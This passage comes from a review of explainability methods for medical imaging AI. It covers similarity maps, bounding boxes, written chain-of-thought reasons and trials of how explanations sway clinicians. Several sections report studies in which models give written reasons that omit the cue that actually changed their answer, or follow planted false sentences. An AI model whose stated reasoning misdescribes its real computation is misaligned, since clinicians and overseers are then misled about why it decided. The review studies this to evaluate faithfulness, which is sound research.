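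Written reports have the same problem. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes a baseline that gives every patient the most common report. On GREEN, an automatic measure of agreement with the radiologist's report with a best score of 1, this baseline scored 0.649 on one outside collection but only 0.188 on another collection. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and Subramanian in which a real X-ray's advantage over a blank one shrank as the model received more of the preceding report. Later sentences apparently depend more on earlier sentences than on the image.

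### Similarity maps

Models that match image and text embeddings allow another kind of heatmap, called a similarity map. Such a model diagnoses by comparing the embedding of the whole X-ray with the embedding of a phrase, and the similarity map shows the same comparison for each patch.

Suppose the phrase has the code (0.6, 0.8) and three patches have the codes (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Their similarities to the phrase are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.8. If the model's image code is the average of the patch codes, its similarity to the phrase is also 0.8 (before any rescaling), so the map is an exact breakdown of the score, like a class activation map. Many models compute the image code differently, for example as a separate summary code that draws on the patches through attention. The map is then a related calculation, and the patches with the highest similarities may not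 be the ones that produced the score.

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on 12,601 cases with 36 kinds of finding, using similarity maps and attention between text and image. The best model, CARZero, had a hit rate of 33% on CheXlocalize and 62% on ChestX-ray14. CLIP, which was trained on general images and captions, reached 3% and 7%. CARZero's hit rate varied widely by finding. On ChestX-ray14 it was 24% for lung nodules and 99% for enlarged hearts, though a fixed point at the centre of the chest might do as well for enlarged hearts.

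Luo and colleagues found that models that diagnosed better also produced better maps, with an R² of 0.92 between AUC and hit rate. That figure comes from only seven models, and the two weakest were the only ones not trained specifically on chest X-rays. The relationship also fails for individual findings, as collapsed lungs, calcifications and nodules were easier to recognise than to locate.

The choice of cut-off also affects the scores. Luo and colleagues measured Dice, which is twice the area shared by the map and the radiologists' outline, divided by the sum of their two areas. Using the best cut-off instead of a fixed 0.5 raised the Dice score of one model, DeViDe, by 11.8 points. All these scores compare maps with radiologists' outlines, so they measure plausibility. XBench has no occlusion test or image swap.

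### Boxes beside the findings

Other models include locations in their output. MAIRA-2 has special tokens for positions on a 100 by 100 grid. It writes each finding as a sentence followed, where appropriate, by the corners of one or more boxes, so a radiologist can check both the sentence and the boxes.

Bannur and colleagues tested this on reports from American hospitals. Of the boxed sentences that agreed with the radiologist's report, 69% had boxes in the right place. Of all boxed sentences, only 33.5% had both a correct statement and a correct box. The model often drew boxes for findings that were not there, so a box is not evidence that a finding is real.

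*CURE* (2026) describes a later model whose training was designed to make its reports more reliable. On one X-ray, CURE and MAIRA-2 each drew a box for the aorta that was about three times as tall as the radiologists' box. CURE also drew a box for a partial lung collapse that the radiologists had not listed.

*Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (Salcan, Ging and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to CT and MRI with a model called RadGrounder. Learning to draw boxes did not noticeably reduce the quality of the model's text. But the boxes mark anatomical structures, because the training examples came from software that outlines organs. If RadGrounder invented a nodule in the left lower lobe, a box around that lobe would still be correct even though the nodule did not exist.

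A doctor can also ask a general model where a finding is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) told models which finding was present on CheXlocalize X-rays and asked which of 64 grid squares showed it best. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for Grad-CAM applied to a classifier and 80.1% for radiologists. With random variation switched off, MedGemma chose one of the same two squares in 96.7% of its answers.

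In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can answer medical questions accurately even when the boxes it draws around the relevant image regions are wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways. Trained only on medical questions and answers, it reached 77.1% accuracy on questions with short fixed answers but produced no boxes in 418 attempts when asked for them. With added examples whose boxes had been shuffled, it produced a box every time and reached 79.7% accuracy, but the average overlap score was 0.021. With true boxes, the overlap rose to 0.390 but accuracy was similar, at 78.4%, so a user who saw only the answers could not have told these last two models apart.

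### Whether the box affects the finding

MAIRA-2 generates text from left to right, so a box that follows a sentence cannot have influenced it. Deleting the box would leave the finding unchanged, so no experiment is needed to show that the box fails the stricter test for built-in explanations. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) states that report models typically write the sentence before the box. It also notes that a separate model that locates phrases in the image can add boxes to an existing report generator's output. These boxes would be post-hoc, but the result would look the same to a doctor.

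If a model draws a box before it answers, researchers can test the box's influence by changing it. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) ran this kind of test on general models that write down coordinates while reasoning about a picture. The researchers replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it, cleared the stored calculations that contained the original, and let the model continue. If they had waited until the model finished, its text might already have included conclusions based on the original coordinates, such as "so A is to the left of B". Many open models did not rely on their coordinates. In a related test of two general models, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that altering image-based steps changed the correctness of answers much less than altering written steps.

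A developer can make the answer depend on the box by using it to select image data. *VGR* (2025) gives the model the boxed part of the image again before it answers, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers supplied a random part instead. Discarding the rest of the image is riskier. When Chen and colleagues cropped medical images to perfectly accurate boxes, four general models lost 0.9 to 18.0 points of accuracy on questions about anatomy and abnormalities. They attribute this to lost context, such as which side of the body the image shows, but acknowledge that cropped images may also be unfamiliar to the models.

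In *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026), a chest CT model answers a list of questions about possible findings before it writes its report. The researchers changed one answer, kept the scan the same and let the model continue. The report followed the changed answer even when that answer was false, so the answers control the text. To test whether the answers depend on the scan, the researchers hid one sixth of it at a time. Hiding one section near the bottom removed 44.2% of reported hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushing into the chest), whereas generating the report again from the intact scan removed none.

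Nobody appears to have tested whether a medical report model's findings depend on its bounding boxes by moving the boxes. The model would have to write each box before the sentence it supports, so that a researcher could move the box before the model continued. If the researcher moved a box from a patient's heart to her shoulder and the next sentence still said that her heart was enlarged, the box would have played no part in the finding.

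## Written reasons from medical vision-language models

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words. Asked whether the woman's heart is enlarged, it might write "Yes, the heart shadow is more than half as wide as the chest." Her doctor can easily check this against the X-ray, but even if it is true, it is an unfaithful explanation if the model answered "yes" because of the portable machine's marker.

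### Reasons before and after the answer

Like MAIRA-2's boxes, a reason that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

Developers can instead have the model write its reasoning first, a format known as chain of thought. The answer can then depend on the reasoning, but the X-ray's codes are still available when the model computes the answer, so the reasoning can also be bypassed. For the X-ray with the marker, there are at least three possibilities:

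- The marker leads directly to "yes", and the sentence about the heart has no effect.
- The marker leads the model to write that the heart is wide, and that sentence leads to "yes".
- The model detects the width of the heart, writes it down and answers from what it wrote.

The text could be identical in all three cases, but it fully explains the answer only in the last.

A jointly trained model can describe its own computation incorrectly, even though the same weights produce the reason and the answer. Training usually rewards text that resembles the examples or leads to the right answer, and does not compare the reason with the network's calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced how a language model added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that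 size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, the method schools teach.

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning explains an answer only if it meets four conditions. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must follow logically. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 14 of the 35 about medical AI assumed that the written steps described the model's computation.

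### Inserting a cue

One way to test an explanation is to add a misleading cue to the input. If the cue changes the answer, the explanation should mention it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray study of this kind by Moll and colleagues. They inserted a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a bounding box. The text cues shifted the explanations more than the image cues did, and more accurate answers did not reliably come with better explanations.

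*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), a study of non-medical images, examined whether models that mention a cue also resist it. The researchers took 50 pictures of coloured shapes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly and added marks pointing to a wrong option. The model chose that option 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. Also adding a written hint for the same option made the explanations more open but the answers worse. The model chose the wrong option 49 times, and only 6 explanations mentioned neither cue.

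Even then, 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint, and just 8 mentioned the marks. Three of the four models tested on these shapes made more errors and left fewer of them unexplained when the hint was added. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list its evidence and any cues first did not reduce its errors. On 40 pictures, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. A hospital's printed marker is also an image cue, so a written explanation may well omit it.

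Misleading text can reach a medical model through ordinary records, for example when doctors copy an old diagnostic error from note to note. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence to each of 8,627 text-only medical questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that the option was correct. The table shows how often each model then chose that option and, for a subset of 1,153 questions, how often its visible response left out the false sentence.

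| Model | Chose the option, fabricated evidence | Chose the option, bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers, and fewer responses mentioned it. The reasoning written before the response mentioned the cue much more often, omitting it in only 2% to 19% of cases. However, a hospital may not be able to read this reasoning, because companies that sell the most capable models usually withhold the full text.

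### Editing the reasoning

Another test leaves the question and image alone and changes the model's reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change too. Bhowal and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, using VQA-RAD, a collection of clinicians' questions about X-rays and other scans. Each model answered 1,000 questions, and the main results come from the roughly 500 with short fixed answers. The test had three steps:

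1. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, changed one clinical detail in the reasoning and recorded the answer that the new text implied. For example, "the heart is enlarged" might become "the heart is normal in size", which implies "no".
3. If the implied answer differed from the original one, the researchers gave the model the edited text and checked whether it switched to the implied answer.

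A switch could mean that the reasoning drives the answer, or only that the model defers to any text it receives. To tell these apart, Bhowal and colleagues either put the same text in the position of the model's own reasoning, so that only the answer remained to be written, or added it to the question under a label. The table shows how often the model switched to the answer the text implied.

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
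|---|---|---|
| In place of its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As "evidence", without the instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As the model's own earlier finding | 16.0% | 45.9% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the content of the edits mattered. For MedGemma, the instruction to trust the evidence accounted for 9 of the 55.9 points, and labeling the text as a senior radiologist's had slightly more effect than labeling it as a student's. Neither the instruction nor the radiologist's seniority made a clear difference for LLaVA-Med, but the way the text was delivered did. LLaVA-Med followed the same text 73.5% of the time when it was placed where the model's own reasoning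 goes, but 16.0% of the time when it was only labeled as the model's own.

Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of the testable questions, but this may be too generous. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer, and a model that changes its answer to match an edited version may only be keeping its text consistent. LLaVA-Med also did not use the requested format, so software had to separate its answer from its justification. In normal use, the justification may not have come before the answer.

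The edited text is also unlike what the model would write about that X-ray, a weakness shared with occlusion tests. A model could pass the test while relying on a shortcut, too. If the marker leads it to write "the heart is enlarged", and that sentence leads to "yes", editing the sentence will change the answer even though the explanation never mentions the marker.

The results also suggest that the image affects MedGemma's answers directly. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey one and kept the edited evidence, the share of answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. For LLaVA-Med it rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%.

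When edited reasoning was inserted as the model's own, some kinds of edits changed the answer much less often than others. Edits to whether a finding was present changed the answer to the one they implied 86.0% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. Edits that swapped left and right did so only 17.2% and 47.4% of the time, though these figures come from 29 and 38 questions. This weakness would not show in an average over all edits, and it matters because confusing the two sides can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

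### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to critics who call reasoning unfaithful whenever it does not mention a cue inserted into the input. They argue that a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer, so an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete.

They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c. Adding a hint turns the question into xₕ, and the model then writes different reasoning, cₕ. The two effects are

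direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives an enlarged heart a probability of 0.30 without a hint. Adding "a professor thinks the heart is enlarged" while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without the hint raises the probability to 0.45, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.30. Much of the hint's influence then comes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor.

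On general-knowledge questions without images, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect of a professor's hint in all three small models they tested, even when the reasoning did not mention it. When the models wrote their reasoning 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two, and it barely rose for hints hidden in formatting. The automatic judge found only 31% of mentions, but two of their other tests gave the same result when they used only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

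Linzmayer and Elhadad found similar hidden influence in medicine. They took 40 pieces of reasoning in which the 14-billion-parameter model had reached the false answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each one at different points, attached the beginning to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish 30 times. The false answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning when the cue had been fabricated evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion.

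This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the cue. It is less reassuring for doctors, who normally read one explanation rather than 16 and cannot see an influence that the text omits. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning need not describe every calculation but require it to include every important cause, which surely includes a cue that changes the answer.

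A second model may detect more than the doctor can. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave another language model a description of corrupted reasoning and had it look for answers that the cues had changed. Using the full reasoning of an open model, it detected 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. It never detected more than 32% from visible responses.

### Training models to explain first

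Another approach is to train models on reasoning that doctors have written. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, collected about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people, some of whom had dementia. Three doctors marked the relevant areas, described what they saw, graded it on standard scales and linked it to a diagnosis. The model learns to write these steps in order, with the diagnosis last. Training minimises

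−Σ log P(next word | image, question, earlier words)

where the earlier words come from the doctors' text. The objective rewards a correct diagnosis whether the model derives it from the grades just before it or directly from the image. Writing the explanation first therefore allows the diagnosis to depend on it, but does not require this.

Models trained on the doctors' steps were more accurate than models trained only on diagnoses or on explanations written by GPT-4.1. But the 1,542 test images came from only nine people, so the models' accuracy on new patients is uncertain.

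Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to train causal reasoning directly in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*. Their model, MedCausalX, locates the anatomy, describes the abnormality and then gives a diagnosis. Its training examples contain a flawed chain of reasoning followed by a corrected one, so that the model learns to check its first attempt. A later training stage rewards correct answers, the right format and "causal consistency", which GPT-4o judges from the text by checking whether each step follows from the one before.

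Across four sets of medical questions, MedCausalX was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the next best model, MedVLM-R1. In MedCausalX's text, 36.4% of items appeared in neither the image nor the reference answer, compared with 47.1% for MedVLM-R1. Model size may explain part of these differences, since MedCausalX has 32 billion parameters and the published MedVLM-R1 has 2 billion.

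MedCausalX's lower rate of invented findings suggests that its statements are more often true. But the consistency reward depends on GPT-4o's assessment of the text, and a coherent chain of reasoning could still have no effect on the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues do not report editing the trained model's reasoning to test for such an effect.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a model to look at a medical image in several stages, and rewards each observation for supporting the answer and for guiding later decisions. The method assesses this by replaying the same history. This comes closer to rewarding faithfulness, but it applies to the choice of what to look at, not to the written reasons.

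### Better reasons or better answers

Many recent medical models learn through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards them for correct final answers. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) found that this training mainly makes a model more likely to give, on the first try, answers it could already reach in one of 16 tries. This improves accuracy, but we can learn little from it about the reasons the models write.

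*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested answers and reasons on 400 medical questions. Reinforcement learning with images raised a model's accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But after this training, the model changed its answer less often when the researchers swapped in another image, 39.8% of the time compared with 48.2% before.

The trained model described something in the image in 70% of its responses, and in 60.9% of those its answer stayed the same when the image was swapped for another. Some of these answers may have been right for both images. Before training, the answer stayed the same in 54.5% of such responses, and the difference could be due to chance. Some descriptions were clearly invented, however. When a version trained only on text was given a chest X-ray and asked "Is the liver normal?", it wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described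 the liver as normal in size and shape.

Writing out reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with one-phrase answers in seven models on five sets of medical questions. Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy, by between 1.4 and 14.3 percentage points. They suggest that an early mistake in describing the image causes errors in later steps, which would mean that the written text does affect the answer.

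Their evidence fits this explanation. When they blurred or removed the image, accuracy fell further with reasoning than without it. On one set of questions, adding expert-level descriptions and boxes around the relevant area raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% without it. A good description may come close to stating the answer, though, so the gain does not show that the model reasoned better.

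Results are mixed on whether models do better when they write their reasoning before the answer or after it. *CardioLens* (2026), a test on heart MRI, found that reasoning first raised two models' accuracy but lowered their recall, so they missed more positive cases. On general images, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that reasoning first helped one model on hard questions and hurt another. Training on explanations mainly made the answers agree between the two orders, which may not be an improvement, because a model that gives the same answer either way may not be using its reasoning.

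Agreement with experts' written reasons measures plausibility, as does agreement with their outlines. *CheXthought* (2026) collected written reasoning about chest X-rays from 2 to 36 radiologists per image. It measures accuracy by agreement with the original report, which reflects one reader's interpretation.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a non-medical study, measured the plausibility of models' written reasons separately from their influence on the models' decisions. It trained four models on reasons written by stronger models. After training, the reasons fitted the images better and agreed with the decisions more often, but changing the reasons affected decisions most in the models without this training.

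## How explanations affect clinicians' decisions

A doctor can understand an explanation, agree with it and still make a worse decision because of it. To find out whether an explanation helps or harms decisions, researchers have to give clinicians real cases, include some wrong AI predictions, and compare the clinicians' diagnoses with and without the explanation.

### Trust and good reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a model will help in an uncertain situation. It defines reliance as a behaviour, the extent to which the model changes someone's answer. Reliance is appropriate when clinicians follow the model where it is more accurate than they are and ignore it where it is less accurate. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means accepting correct outputs and rejecting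 wrong ones.

They studied clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, and measured reliance with the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates 28 weeks, the model estimates 24, and she settles on 26. She has moved two of the four weeks towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 2/4 = 0.5. If the fetus is 25 weeks old, the model was closer than she was, so moving towards it was good reliance. If the fetus is 29 weeks old, she was closer, so moving towards the model was over-reliance. Keeping her estimate of 28 weeks in the first case would have been under-reliance.

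Doctors' average accuracy can improve even when they rely on a model poorly. A doctor who is right 60% of the time alone and accepts every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time will improve by ten percentage points without catching any of the model's mistakes.

### Heatmaps of biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased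 model. About half also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the full loss.

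One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the trial by Malcom and Smith. An engineer might have recognised a shortcut, but a clinician would have to work out from the highlighted bones that the model was using age, and then discount the prediction.

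Other heatmap trials have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with an explainable model and 79.1% with a black box. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists can check a highlighted spot for a lesion by eye, which may be why explanations helped more here than with respiratory failure, where the cause is not in one place.

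### Boxes and similar X-rays

A 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology* tested two kinds of explanation on 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the important area of the X-ray, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the patient's image resembled it.

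When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for physicians shown similar X-rays. When the advice was wrong, physicians shown boxes were right 23.6% of the time and those shown similar X-rays 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as relying on the AI without checking its advice. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice, so they may not have noticed that the explanation influenced them.

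Comparisons with a typical case are the kind of explanation built into a prototype network, while boxes resemble post-hoc heatmaps. But three radiologists prepared both by hand, so neither described how a model worked. The study also had no group without explanations.

### Sentences beside heatmaps

In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: a prediction alone, a prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a prediction with a written explanation, and a prediction with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the predictions. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the classifier's predictions were correct. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation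 was factually correct.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions (no explanation, a written explanation, a heatmap, or both) did not differ significantly, but differences appeared when correct and wrong predictions were analyzed separately. When the prediction was wrong, participants given only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. When the written explanation described the X-ray mostly correctly but supported a wrong diagnosis, participants who read it were 10.1% more likely to agree with the diagnosis than those given no explanation.

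The same tendency to agree helped when the prediction was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone. Text made them more willing to accept predictions in general, but no better at telling good ones from bad.

Text and heatmap explanations together worked best when correct predictions came with good explanations and wrong predictions with poor ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When explanation quality did not match the correctness of the prediction, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Developers can't count on a match, because a model may give a fluent explanation for a wrong prediction.

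### What newer trials add

Nicolson and colleagues tested a built-in explanation with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. Their model, a version of ProtoPNet, estimated the age of a fetus from an image and explained the estimate by pointing to similar parts of training images. The clinicians estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the explanation too. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, but the last improvement was not significant.

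The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, reducing one's error by 7.1 days and increasing another's by 4.6. The share of estimates that showed good reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could be due to chance. Confidence increased slightly, while trust did not change significantly. One participant complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

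The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better on average by following it more. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is the opposite of the problem in the trial of biased models, and an explanation that made everyone more sceptical would have reduced these clinicians' accuracy. Because the three stages came in a fixed order, practice could account for some of the improvement. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models, calls this the only reader study of prototype explanations with clinicians.

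Language models offer another form of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (for the list, the accuracy of its first diagnosis) and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

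| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Match: right diagnosis, correct explanation | Match: right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Match: wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists judge whether to follow the advice. That fits the comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, but not the comparison with those who saw only one diagnosis, who accepted wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw the reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when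 the reasoning was faulty, which suggests that they were not checking the steps closely.

Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right on one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. That would have added five percentage points for a radiologist who accepted every answer. Reasoning still had an advantage over a diagnosis alone in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers and explanations were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this removed many of the cases where the format could matter most. The rate at which radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses with reasoning is based on only four cases.

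In a smaller study from 2025, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions lowered their confidence by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. Correct predictions raised it by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Both differences favour explanations, but the standard errors are large.

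### Why ratings do not measure reliance

Many studies ask clinicians what they think of an explanation instead of testing how it affects their decisions. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, May 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians and medical students, who rated eight explanation formats for chest X-rays, and the option of no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. A box combined with a written report was the most understandable multimodal explanation, with an average of 4.18. The report alone scored 3.70, the box alone 3.67, no explanation 3.24 and a heatmap 2.73.

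Across all formats, the same participants trusted 50% of the false AI diagnoses they saw. Even with the box and report, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each format came with only one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis, so differences in error rates between formats may reflect how hard the cases were.

A rating of an explanation can't show whether a clinician rejects wrong predictions. A clear report supporting the wrong diagnosis deserves a high score for understandability, and its clarity may make the error more convincing. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Yet they rejected more wrong predictions with the heatmaps.

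Higher trust ratings don't show that explanations help clinicians, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' trust was slightly higher when the AI's reasons overlapped more with their own, with a correlation of 0.087. Such overlap would also raise trust in a model that gave familiar reasons while relying on a shortcut.

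*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews about cancer staging, which show that an explanation can help clinicians detect errors without creating strong trust. The type of explanation closest to clinical reasoning created the strongest trust. Another type, which let radiologists check individual lesions, created only basic trust, but it lowered their confidence when it exposed mistakes, as good reliance requires.

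### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have measured clinicians' reliance on both built-in and post-hoc explanations of comparable models. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) notes that user studies often test only one explanation method.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) comes close to directly comparing built-in and post-hoc explanations on multimodal data. Ten clinicians in Pavia reviewed the records of COVID-19 patients, which combined clinical details, laboratory results and features extracted from chest X-rays. The models predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital. The built-in explanation came from a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from a diagram of linked factors. The two post-hoc methods, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, explained a separate black-box model. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision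 tree to cases similar to the patient's.

The clinicians preferred SHAP and rated the built-in explanation lowest for understandability and usefulness in decisions. However, they saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed with the prediction, so the study can't show how each method affected their decisions.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these patients were probably borderline cases.

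Kayser and colleagues measured clinicians' reliance, and they class their written explanations as self-explaining and their heatmaps as post-hoc. But their network generates the text after predicting the finding, so the text fails the stricter test for built-in explanations. Their trial therefore compares text with heatmaps and doesn't show whether built-in and post-hoc explanations affect reliance differently.

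Researchers could now compare built-in and post-hoc explanations directly by randomly assigning clinicians to see MedicalPatchNet's predictions alone, with its patch scores, or with a Grad-CAM heatmap of the same network. Every group would see the same predictions, so any difference in their decisions would come from the explanations. The study would have to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions.

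Such a trial would also have to be large. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could measure the benefit of showing heatmaps with a biased model's predictions only to within about five percentage points either way. Halving that margin with the same design would take about 1,800 clinicians. The difference between two kinds of explanation may well be smaller than the difference between an explanation and none.
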